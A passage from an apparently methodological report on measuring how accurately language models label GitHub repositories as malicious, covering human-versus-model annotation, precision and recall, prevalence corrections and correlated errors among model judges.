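Some researchers dispute the assumption behind all these precautions, that human labels are a better standard than a model's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, the three of them and 13 language models separately labelled 100 texts using the same codebook.

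In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the human coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Only Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model, did clearly worse.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies with higher agreement, models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% of the time when they split. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, and that a model that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong. Rewriting one vague codebook raised alpha among the people from 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models, which supports this conclusion.

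The human standard in this comparison was low, though. The three coders did no training or pilot coding and never discussed difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The result therefore shows only that models can match people who have read the codebook but haven't practised with it.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) used trained coders and asked which labels were better. Three people and five models applied a codebook of 72 categories to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two coders as the number of categories both applied to a message, divided by the number either applied. This overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, which would usually be taken to mean that the models had done badly.

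An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then judged 855 pairs of labels without knowing who had produced them. In 555 of these pairs, one label came from a person and the other from a model, and the expert had a preference in 515. The expert preferred the human label 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), but the results varied widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's label in 59% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37%.

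For some categories, the expert rejected labels that the human coders tended to agree on. The coders were fairly consistent about when a message concerned English language skills, but the expert thought they applied the category too narrowly and more often sided with the models. For other categories, such as adapting a task to different ability levels, the expert strongly preferred the human labels. Liu and colleagues point out that they had only one expert and one codebook, and that another expert might have sided with the coders.

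### What inspecting the code can settle

Both studies concern texts whose meaning is open to interpretation, such as teachers' messages, so there is no independent way to check a label. An analyst can check a repository's label, though, by unpacking its zip archive. If the archive contains a password stealer, a "safe" label is wrong, whether a person or a model assigned it.

This also limits the use of disagreement to find difficult cases, which Nakamura and colleagues recommend. If three people and 13 models all called the fake game cheat benign, the team would treat it as an easy case and look no further. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, counting all the ambiguous texts as negative for one end and as positive for the other, which gives 3% to 7% when applied to the 40 disputed repositories. They warn that the range will be too narrow if a team overlooks ambiguous texts,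 so it would leave out malware disguised well enough that nobody disputed its label.

In a blind comparison like the one by Liu and colleagues, the expert would have to inspect the code and downloads before choosing between the labels, without knowing who assigned them.

Coders can't settle every dispute about malice by rereading the code. They may all agree that the consultant's tool tries leaked passwords on a login page, and still disagree about whether the line requiring a signed contract is sincere. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul ran into the same limit when they reread the 12 code pairs. In one pair, they found a logical error that both of them had missed, and changed the label. In seven others, they had to use their definition to decide whether two methods with different algorithms or encodings did the same task, because they could already see both methods.

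For disputes like these, the two studies give little reason to assume that people read better than current models. Human labels are still worth using in the reference set because the model under test did not produce them.

The reference set should have separate columns for what the README describes and what the inspection found. It should also keep both coders' original labels, each adjudicator's ruling and reasons, and the repository's sampling weight. Suppose two adjudicators rule separately on the 40 disputed repositories. They agree that 18 are malicious and 12 are benign, but disagree on the other 10. The team can then report that between 4.8% and 5.8% of the sample is malicious, depending on those 10, and anyone who doubts a ruling can look it up.

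## Measuring the model's error rates against the reference set

To check how often the model's labels are wrong, a team can compare them with an adjudicated reference set. Most uses of the labels depend on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Many researchers summarise the comparison with Cohen's kappa, as they would for two human coders, but kappa combines both kinds of error into one number.

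### Why kappa is a poor final score

Kappa would not change if the model and the reference set traded labels. That symmetry suits two coders when nobody knows which is right, but here the team has adopted the reference set as its standard, so every disagreement counts as a mistake by the model. A false alarm hurts the owner of a harmless repository, while a miss hurts people who download a malicious one.

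Suppose that 100 of 1,000 repositories are malicious. Kappa is 0.73 both for a model that flags 60 of the malicious repositories and no benign ones, and for a model that flags all 100 malicious repositories and 62 benign ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that correcting for chance has no purpose once researchers know the right labels. A team should instead report precision (the share of flagged repositories that are malicious), recall (the share of malicious repositories that the model flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of benign repositories that the model flags). Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but they can give very different impressions of the model's accuracy when benign repositories are common.

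*Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (Özkan, Babur and van den Brand, 2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether GitHub repositories followed domain-driven design, a way of organising software around the business it serves. Measured against a human assessor's labels on 50 repositories, the model's labels had a kappa of 0.77, a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 91.2%. These figures imply that the model wrongly accepted 2 of the 16 repositories that the assessor had rejected, a false-positive rate of 12.5%.

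Precision was high partly because the assessor had accepted 34 of the 50. If only one repository in ten had used the design, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 45%. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from about 3% to 36%.

### Estimating error rates for 20,000 repositories

Suppose a model labels 20,000 repositories and flags 2,000 as malicious. Coders inspect the code and downloads of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged repositories, drawn at random from each group. They find 150 malicious repositories among the flagged ones and 12 among the unflagged ones. Each flagged repository in the sample represents 10 in the collection, and each unflagged one represents 45:

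| Estimate for the collection | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 540 | 17,460 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,040 | 17,960 | 20,000 |

Precision is 1,500 / 2,000, or 75%. Recall is 1,500 / 2,040, or about 74%. The false-positive rate is 500 / 17,960, or 2.8%.

Without weighting, the model would look much better at finding malware than it is. It flagged 150 of the 162 malicious repositories in the sample, an apparent recall of 93%. The false-positive rate would appear to be 11%, four times the weighted rate. Precision needs no weighting because it is calculated only from the flagged repositories. Kappa is 0.76 in the sample and 0.71 after weighting. The unweighted kappa is almost the same as Özkan and colleagues' 0.77, although their model's precision was 94%.

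The estimated total of 2,040 has a standard error of about 163:

√[2,000² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 200 × 0.90 + 18,000² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400 × 0.98] ≈ 163

The factors 0.90 and 0.98 are the shares of each group that the coders have not checked. The 95% interval for the total is about 1,720 to 2,360. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 malicious repositories in the unflagged sample, since finding one more would add 45 to the total. For the same reason, recall could plausibly be from 61% to 83%. Coding another 400 unflagged repositories would narrow the interval from about ±320 to ±240, while coding another 400 flagged ones would narrow it only to ±300.

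The raw count of 2,000 flags is close to the true number of malicious repositories, even though a quarter of the flags are wrong, because the 500 false alarms almost cancel out the 540 misses. The errors would not cancel out in a collection where only 500 of 20,000 repositories were malicious. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model would flag about 910 repositories, of which about 370 would be malicious. The raw count would be nearly double the true number, and precision would be 40%.

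A team also has to decide how to count repositories that the model failed to label. In a pilot study for MalTotal, Zhao and colleagues gave 250 malicious repositories to DeepSeek-V3. When the model received the full code, a quarter of the repositories were too long for it to process, and it missed about 4% of the rest. Counting the overlong repositories as misses lowers recall from 96% to about 72%. The pilot contained no benign repositories, so it could not measure false alarms.

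The label "cannot tell from metadata" raises the same problem. A malicious repository with that label counts as a miss if nobody will open the repositories that receive it, but not if a person will open every one. The team should choose the rule before it calculates any scores.

### Recalculating the Riverside figures

Masud and Faloutsos judged 85 of 100 flagged repositories to be malicious. The 95% interval for precision is about 77% to 91%, so between 7,100 and 8,400 of their 9,294 flagged repositories were malicious by the standard of their hand check. The best estimate is 7,900, or 36% of the roughly 22,200 repositories that GPT-3.5 processed. The paper's figure of 26% is lower because its denominator also includes repositories that the model never processed.

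Nobody checked the other 12,900 repositories, so recall could be high or low:

| Malicious share of the other 12,900 | Missed | Malicious in total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 8,030 | 98% |
| 11% | 1,420 | 9,320 | 85% |
| 30% | 3,870 | 11,770 | 67% |

If 11% were malicious, the raw count of 9,294 would be almost exactly right. Hand-checking a random sample of 300 of these repositories would have shown whether the share was near 11%, to within about four percentage points.

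The existing check does give a rough minimum for the false-positive rate. About 1,400 of the flags were false alarms. Even if all 12,900 other repositories were benign, the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the benign ones. If some of the 12,900 were malicious, the rate would be higher.

These error rates come from a 2023 model and are a poor guide to current ones. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tested 59 models on sorting texts, and the best low-cost ones matched 97% to 99% of the reference labels, far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the test included only texts on which three other leading models had all agreed, which probably removed many hard cases. A team using a newer model still needs to measure that model's errors on repositories.

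### Correcting a count for labelling errors

A team that has hand-labelled a random sample from each group can estimate the number of malicious repositories directly, as in the example. Other methods help when the team wants to reuse the error rates on a new collection or to study how malicious repositories differ from benign ones.

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect screening tests:

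true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If every repository in the example were benign, the model would still flag 2.8%. If every one were malicious, it would flag 73.5%. It actually flags 10%, which is about a tenth of the way between those figures:

(0.10 − 0.028) / (0.735 − 0.028) = 0.102

This again gives 2,040 malicious repositories, as it must when the error rates come from the same collection. Suppose the team then runs the model on 20,000 newer repositories and it flags 1,000, or 5%. The formula gives a true share of about 3.1%, or just over 600 repositories, without any new hand-labelling.

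That estimate assumes that recall and the false-positive rate have not changed. If the false-positive rate is 4% for the newer repositories, only about 290 are malicious. Recall can also change with the mix of malware, even if the model stays the same. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, models found 83% of binary droppers (hidden programs that install other malware) but only 45% of the cases where encryption disguised the code.

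The formula's divisor, recall minus the false-positive rate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions, and J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates could make the more accurate model look worse, with an interval that excluded the truth. A team that corrected its 2023 and 2026 counts with the same error rates could likewise report a fall in malicious repositories when the number had risen.

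No correction can help if the model flags nothing. This happened in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that look for defects in the work of automated transaction agents. From the rate of zero alone, a reader could not have told whether there were no defects or the model had missed them all.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction more carefully. A model judged whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 hand-labelled pairs, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and stated that they assumed the rates were constant. To calculate intervals, they repeatedly redrew whole papers, because pairs from one paper are related. They also varied the error rates to account for the small hand-labelled sample. A team whose sample contains copied repositories could redraw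 whole groups of copies in the same way.

Prediction-powered inference, from a 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, subtracts the average error in a random hand-labelled sample from the model's flagged share. It does not need separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. Coders who labelled a random 600 of the 20,000 repositories would expect to find about 15 false alarms (2.5%) and 16 misses (2.7%). The flagged share would therefore be 0.2 percentage points too low, and the corrected share would be 10.2%.

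The method works whatever pattern the model's mistakes follow, and more accurate models give narrower intervals. But the hand-labelled sample has to represent the collection the team is studying. If the team reused the old sample for the newer repositories, it would again add 0.2 percentage points and get 5.2%, or 1,040 malicious repositories. If the model's error rates haven't changed, the right answer is just over 600. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends Rogan and Gladen's formula for this reason, because the formula still works when malicious repositories become rarer, provided that the model's error rates stay the same.

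When the hand-labelled sample does come from the same collection, prediction-powered inference is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They also describe a tuned version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. For the 20,000 repositories, 600 hand labels would give roughly these intervals:

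| Sample and method | 95% interval around 2,040 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, hand labels only | ±480 |
| Random sample, Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±470 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ±360 |
| Random sample, tuned version | ±330 |
| 200 flagged and 400 unflagged, weighted | ±320 |

Rogan and Gladen's formula barely improves on using hand labels alone, and Lee and colleagues found that it can do worse. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat hand labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

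Design-based supervised learning is useful when the team wants to explain the labels as well as count them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In its simplest form, each repository starts with the model's label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If coders have checked the repository, the analyst adds a correction:

adjusted label = model's label + (reference label − model's label) / probability of being checked

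The coders checked one in ten flagged repositories, so a false alarm gets an adjusted label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. They checked one in 45 unflagged repositories, so a malicious one they found there gets 45. Neither number makes sense as a label for a single repository, but the adjusted labels add up to 2,040. The full method can also use other facts about a repository to predict its reference label before making the correction.

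The analyst can then use the adjusted labels in a regression, for instance to test whether malicious repositories became more common after 2020. Raw labels could lead to the wrong conclusion if the model missed more malware in newer repositories. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The method requires every repository to have a known, nonzero probability of being checked. The Riverside study fails this requirement because no unflagged repository could be hand-checked.

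All these corrections treat the reference labels as correct. If the coders overlook a password stealer in a zip archive, every method will count that repository as benign.

### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

A team may have no independent way to check its labels, especially if they describe what a README means rather than what the code does. It can still test whether the model does as well as another human coder would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The procedure requires at least three people to label the same random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

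Suppose the coders are A, B and C. The analyst sets A aside and compares both A's labels and the model's with those of B and C. If A labels a repository benign but B, C and the model label it malicious, the model wins on that repository. If A and the model match B and C equally well, the tie counts as a win for both. The analyst calculates how often the model does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the model, then repeats the comparison, setting aside B and then C.

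Because a model is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues allow it to do slightly worse. They suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points when the coders are experts, 15 when they are skilled annotators and 10 when they are crowd workers. The model passes if a statistical test, adjusted for the repeated comparisons, shows that it stays within the allowance for at least half of the coders. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt, but results varied with the task. In judging photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model they tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

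When malicious repositories are rare, a model can pass the basic test without finding any of them. Suppose three experts agree on the labels of 100 repositories, three of which are malicious, and a model labels all 100 benign. The model ties with each expert on 97 repositories and loses on three. This puts it three percentage points behind, within the allowance of 20, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and a team should use it here and report recall as well.

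A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem in the example. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, it allows disagreement to increase by up to a tenth of its original level. The three experts never disagree, so the allowance is zero and the model that calls everything benign fails. The test also works when different people label different items. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the models passed 71 times with a standard prompt and 95 times with each model's best prompt.

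The result also depends on which human labels the team uses. Parikh ran Calderon and colleagues' test on six models that had labelled chatbot conversations. Four passed against the three people's original labels, but none passed against the adjudicated ones. Adjudication had made the people agree more with each other, so each person was harder to beat. The original labels are the right comparison for a team that wants to replace one coder before adjudication, but a pass against them does not show that the model can replace the whole process.

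Neither test can reveal a mistake that the model shares with all the coders, such as calling a copied trojan repository benign.

### Matching the error rates to the use

A team should decide which errors it can accept before it looks at the model's scores:

| Use of the labels | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Counting malicious repositories | A corrected total with an interval; false alarms and misses may cancel out |
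| Comparing years or programming languages | Separate error rates for each group, or adjusted labels |
| Removing repositories | Very high precision and a very low false-positive rate |
| Choosing repositories for people to review | High recall, with few enough false alarms for the reviewers to handle |

The model in the worked example could support a good estimate of the total, but using it to remove repositories would punish about 500 owners by mistake. Owners can appeal to GitHub to reinstate a repository, but an appeal takes time and some owners may not bother, so the number of successful appeals would not reliably show how many removals were wrong.

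*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) reports that administrators of package registries accept that an automatic scanner will miss some attacks, but want it to flag at most 0.001% of benign packages, and even fewer if it blocks packages without review. The example's false-positive rate is about 2,800 times that limit. Even a rate of 0.1% would be too high for them, because malicious packages are so rare that most alerts would still be false.

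A model may suit different uses depending on the kind of evidence. In the study of malicious Python packages, 93% of the models' reports of encryption-based disguise were correct, although the models missed more than half of the cases. Those reports would be safer grounds for removing a package than the reports of binary droppers, only 25% of which were correct. But the models missed few binary droppers, so those reports would be more useful to a reviewer who can check each one.

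A first filter should flag doubtful cases. Nakibly and Babo instructed theirs to do so when looking for hidden attacks on coding agents. Suppose a broader prompt raised recall in the worked example from 74% to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%. The model would flag about 5,500 repositories instead of 2,000, and precision would fall to 35%. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 920 hours instead of 330. The reviewers would see about 1,940 of the 2,040 malicious repositories instead of 1,500. They would see none of the other 100 unless the team also gave them a random sample of the repositories the model hadn't flagged.

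## Testing whether models make the same mistakes

A team without a reference set may run a second model on the same repositories and report how often the two agree. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 repositories are malicious, and that models A and B flag them as follows:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 55 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
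| Benign | 60 | 5 | 5 | 830 | 900 |

The models agree on 980 repositories, and their kappa is 0.91, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. But only 60 of the 125 repositories that each model flags are malicious, so each model's precision is 48%. Each model's recall is 60%.

B's labels add almost no information to A's. Of the 115 repositories that both models flag, 48% are malicious, the same share as among all the repositories A flags. If B's mistakes had been unrelated to A's, both models would have flagged only about 41 repositories, and 88% of those would have been malicious.

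Kappa can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how many repositories both models flag, only one flags, or neither flags. It would still be 0.91 if all 115 repositories that both models flagged were malicious.

### Predicting agreement from error rates

With a reference set, the team can work out how much two models should agree if their errors are independent. A and B each flag 60% of malicious repositories and 7.2% of benign ones. If their errors are independent given the true label, they will both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of malicious repositories and both flag 0.072 × 0.072 = 0.5% of benign ones. The team then compares these predictions with what happened:

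| | Expected if errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories that both miss | 16 | 35 |
| Benign repositories that both flag | 5 | 60 |
| Repositories on which the models disagree | 169 | 20 |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated, so a high kappa alone is not a warning sign. Two such models, each with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would have an expected kappa of 0.85. Agreement well above what the models' error rates predict is a warning sign that they make the same mistakes.

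A simpler version of the test is to count how often B repeats A's mistakes. B flags 60 of A's 65 false alarms (92%), but only 7% of all benign repositories. It also misses 35 of the 40 malicious repositories that A misses (88%), compared with 40% of all malicious repositories.

This version needs no new hand-labelling because the team can run a second model on the repositories that coders have already checked. In the previous section's example, coders checked 600 repositories and found 50 false alarms and 12 misses by one model. If the second model repeats 45 of the 50 false alarms, the 95% interval for the repeat rate is 79% to 96%, far above any plausible false-positive rate. If it repeats 9 of the 12 misses, the interval is 47% to 91%. If the second model misses half of all malware anyway, that interval may be too wide to show whether the two models tend to miss the same malware. Estimating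 the second model's overall error rates still requires the sampling weights.

Mistakes in the reference labels can look like errors the models share. If the human coders missed a password stealer and both models flagged the repository, the test will count two correct answers as a shared false alarm. Someone should therefore recheck the code wherever both models disagree with the reference label, with a random sample of other repositories mixed in.

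Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a similar test on models that grade essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. They took the 84 wrong grades in which Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers, was most confident. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96% of their verdicts. The expected rate was already about 50%, because the models tended to give lower grades than people did. They estimated this rate from how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same correct grade. Human raters had disagreed about most of the texts that received these 84 grades, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

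### The effective number of votes

The correlation of errors, written φ (phi), measures how far two models go wrong together. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong, then:

φ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

It is 0 when the models err together as often as their separate error rates predict, and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. A and B are each wrong about 105 of the 1,000 repositories, and they share 95 of these errors:

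φ = (0.095 − 0.105²) / (0.105 × 0.895) = 0.89

A formula from survey statistics converts φ into an effective number of votes, which is how many independent coders would carry the same information as the panel. For k models with an average φ between pairs:

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For A and B this is 2 / 1.89, or 1.06. The formula assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated.

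When malicious repositories are rare, it is better to calculate φ separately for malicious and benign ones. A and B each miss 40% of malicious repositories but wrongly flag only 7% of benign ones, so both models' errors would cluster among the malicious repositories even if the errors were otherwise unrelated. This clustering alone would produce a φ of 0.10 for the whole collection. Calculated separately, φ is 0.79 for malicious repositories and 0.92 for benign ones, so clustering explains little of the overlap in errors in this example.

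In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent votes. Five models would have been equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

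The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had kept the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. With independent errors, about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong, instead of one in 11.

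Ambiguity does not explain most of the shortfall, although some of the errors are matters of opinion because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people had disagreed about. Sorting the pairs into three levels of human disagreement and allowing each model's error rates to differ between levels explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate task with definite right answers, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, it was worth 1.99 votes, even though its majority vote was right 93% of the time.

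People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on the main dataset and 4.8 and 4.0 on two others, which implies a φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably make people look more independent than they are. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, so the estimate leaves out habits that two particular coders might share, for example because they trained together. The same 100 people also supplied the right answers, so a mistake that most of them made did not count as an error.

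### Substitutes for a second coder

A team that cannot find a second person can choose among several substitutes. They differ in which mistakes they could reveal:

| Second coder | Evidence on shared errors | What agreement can test |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Rao and Callison-Burch: 71 of 82 verdicts unchanged for one model, all unchanged for another | Stability |
| The same model at another temperature | Kohli: raising the temperature of all nine models left them worth 2.17 votes | Stability when answers are more random |
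| A sibling from the same company | Kohli: φ of 0.44 for both same-company pairs | Quirks of one version |
| Another company's model | Kohli: average φ of 0.39, with pairs from 0.16 to 0.60 | Quirks of one company's models, if φ is low |
| A person | Kohli: φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people | Reproducibility by people |

Kohli's temperature result shows only that extra randomness did not make different models' mistakes less alike. Kohli compared the models with each other at a higher temperature, not one model with itself.

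Using another company's model doesn't ensure that it makes different mistakes. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine models were worth. The best models tended to fail on the same difficult items.

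*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale, using answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

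Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A newer, better model will therefore make fewer mistakes, but competing models may share a larger proportion of them.

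Kim and colleagues' measure does not work for two labels. If the only choices are "malicious" and "benign", two models that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so the result is always 100%. A team with two labels should use φ or the repeat rate instead.

Replacing a model with a more expensive one from the same company does not necessarily help either. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with their three language models, and the new models still repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors.

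Two models that each agree closely with people may still check each other poorly, because they can make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two language models judged whether answers to riddles were correct. Each model agreed with the human annotators at a kappa of about 0.8, and the annotators agreed with each other at about the same level. But the two models shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both were too lenient towards the strongest models' answers. Either model might have acceptably replaced one human annotator, but replacing both annotators with the two models would have hidden that leniency.

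*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) had seven models look for six features, such as synchronous dancing, in texts about other cultures. On every feature, the models agreed with each other less than the human coders did. For dancing, the average kappa between models was only 0.35. Inaccurate models can disagree often and still share many mistakes, so this low agreement does not show that their errors were independent. The calculation for A and B gives a kappa of just 0.23 with no shared errors, so models with a kappa of 0.35 may or may not share many mistakes, depending on their error rates.

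If a person is unavailable, the best substitute is a model whose φ with the first model is low on the team's own reference set. Picking a model from a different company is not a reliable way to get a low φ, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a φ of 0.60 with Claude and 0.16 with Llama 4 Scout. A team that compares many pairs should choose one using half of the reference set and measure its φ again on the other half, because the lowest of 36 values is likely to be low partly by luck. The second model also has to be reasonably accurate, because agreement with a model that labels at random is not evidence that a label is correct, even though the two models' errors are uncorrelated.

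### Inferring error rates from agreement alone

Some researchers try to estimate error rates without any reference labels. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with provisional labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates each coder's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, giving more weight to coders who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

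This can work because the pattern of votes contains some information about accuracy. Three models can vote on a repository in eight ways, and since the shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, they provide seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of malicious repositories and each model's recall and false-positive rate. The figures are just enough to solve for the unknowns if the models' errors are independent given the true label.

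Suppose a team adds a model C to A and B. C is much better than either, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. It finds 90 of the 100 malicious repositories and wrongly flags 18 benign ones. Dawid and Skene's method would give roughly these results:

| | True precision | True recall | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 48% | 60% | 100% | 92% |
| C | 83% | 90% | 56% | 44% |

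A and B almost always agree, which would be very unlikely if they were inaccurate and made their mistakes independently. The method therefore rates them as highly accurate and rates C as poor because it often disagrees with them. It would give the final label "malicious" to all 135 repositories that A or B flagged, although only 65 of them are malicious. C alone would have found 90 malicious repositories with 18 false alarms.

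Real panels may not fail so badly. In Kohli's experiments, the method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. On another dataset it scored 89.5%, slightly above the majority vote's 88.7%. But a team without reference labels would not know whether the method had done better or worse than the majority vote.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically overestimated the recall of those two tests by 9 percentage points, and sometimes by almost 40.

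Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried the usual statistical checks for correlated tests. The checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. A team that relied on these checks could easily discount its most independent models.

Newer methods allow for correlated errors, but they need other assumptions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of models that describes how strongly their votes are correlated. If these terms are the same for malicious and benign repositories, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If the terms differ, the amount of agreement between models is also evidence. For example, if models agree much more on malicious repositories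 than on benign ones, close agreement can suggest that a repository is malicious even when each model's vote is uninformative on its own.

Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the older methods on three datasets about relevance, toxicity and summaries. However, the extra terms make the unknowns harder to estimate from the votes. With three models, the simpler version of their method has ten unknowns instead of seven, but the votes provide only seven figures. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same difficulty with veterinary tests, where a term for correlated errors left too little information for a unique answer.

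Adding more models provides more data but may not show which kind of correlation is present. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that it is usually very hard to distinguish two common forms of correlation with ten or fewer tests. As an alternative, it discusses a partial gold standard, which is a trusted result for some of the patients. The hand-labelled reference set serves the same purpose for repositories.

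Another approach is to treat shared bias as one possible explanation for agreement. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a system that tracks two possibilities after each new review, that the label is correct and that the reviewers share a bias towards it. They prove that a method that assumes reviewers err independently can assign near-certainty to a wrong label as biased reviews accumulate. They also show that further reviews are useless if reviewers would approve the label equally often under either explanation. For the fake game cheat, having a tenth model read the README may be useless in this way, whereas opening the zip archive is not. But the system requires estimates of how often reviewers err with and without the bias, which a team would have to get from labelled examples.

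Despite these problems, Dawid and Skene's method may help a team that has no reference labels and would otherwise accept one model's answers. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. But the team should not report the estimated error rates as if it had measured them.

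### When five new models give the same labels

The best evidence for trusting agreement between models comes from *Code as a Weapon*, a study of malicious-code prompts in which Young and Moody had five models label 6,675 prompts from eight collections. They had already published an earlier five-model panel's labels for 3,133 of these prompts in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Where both panels reached a majority, their majority labels matched 97.6% of the time (kappa = 0.952).

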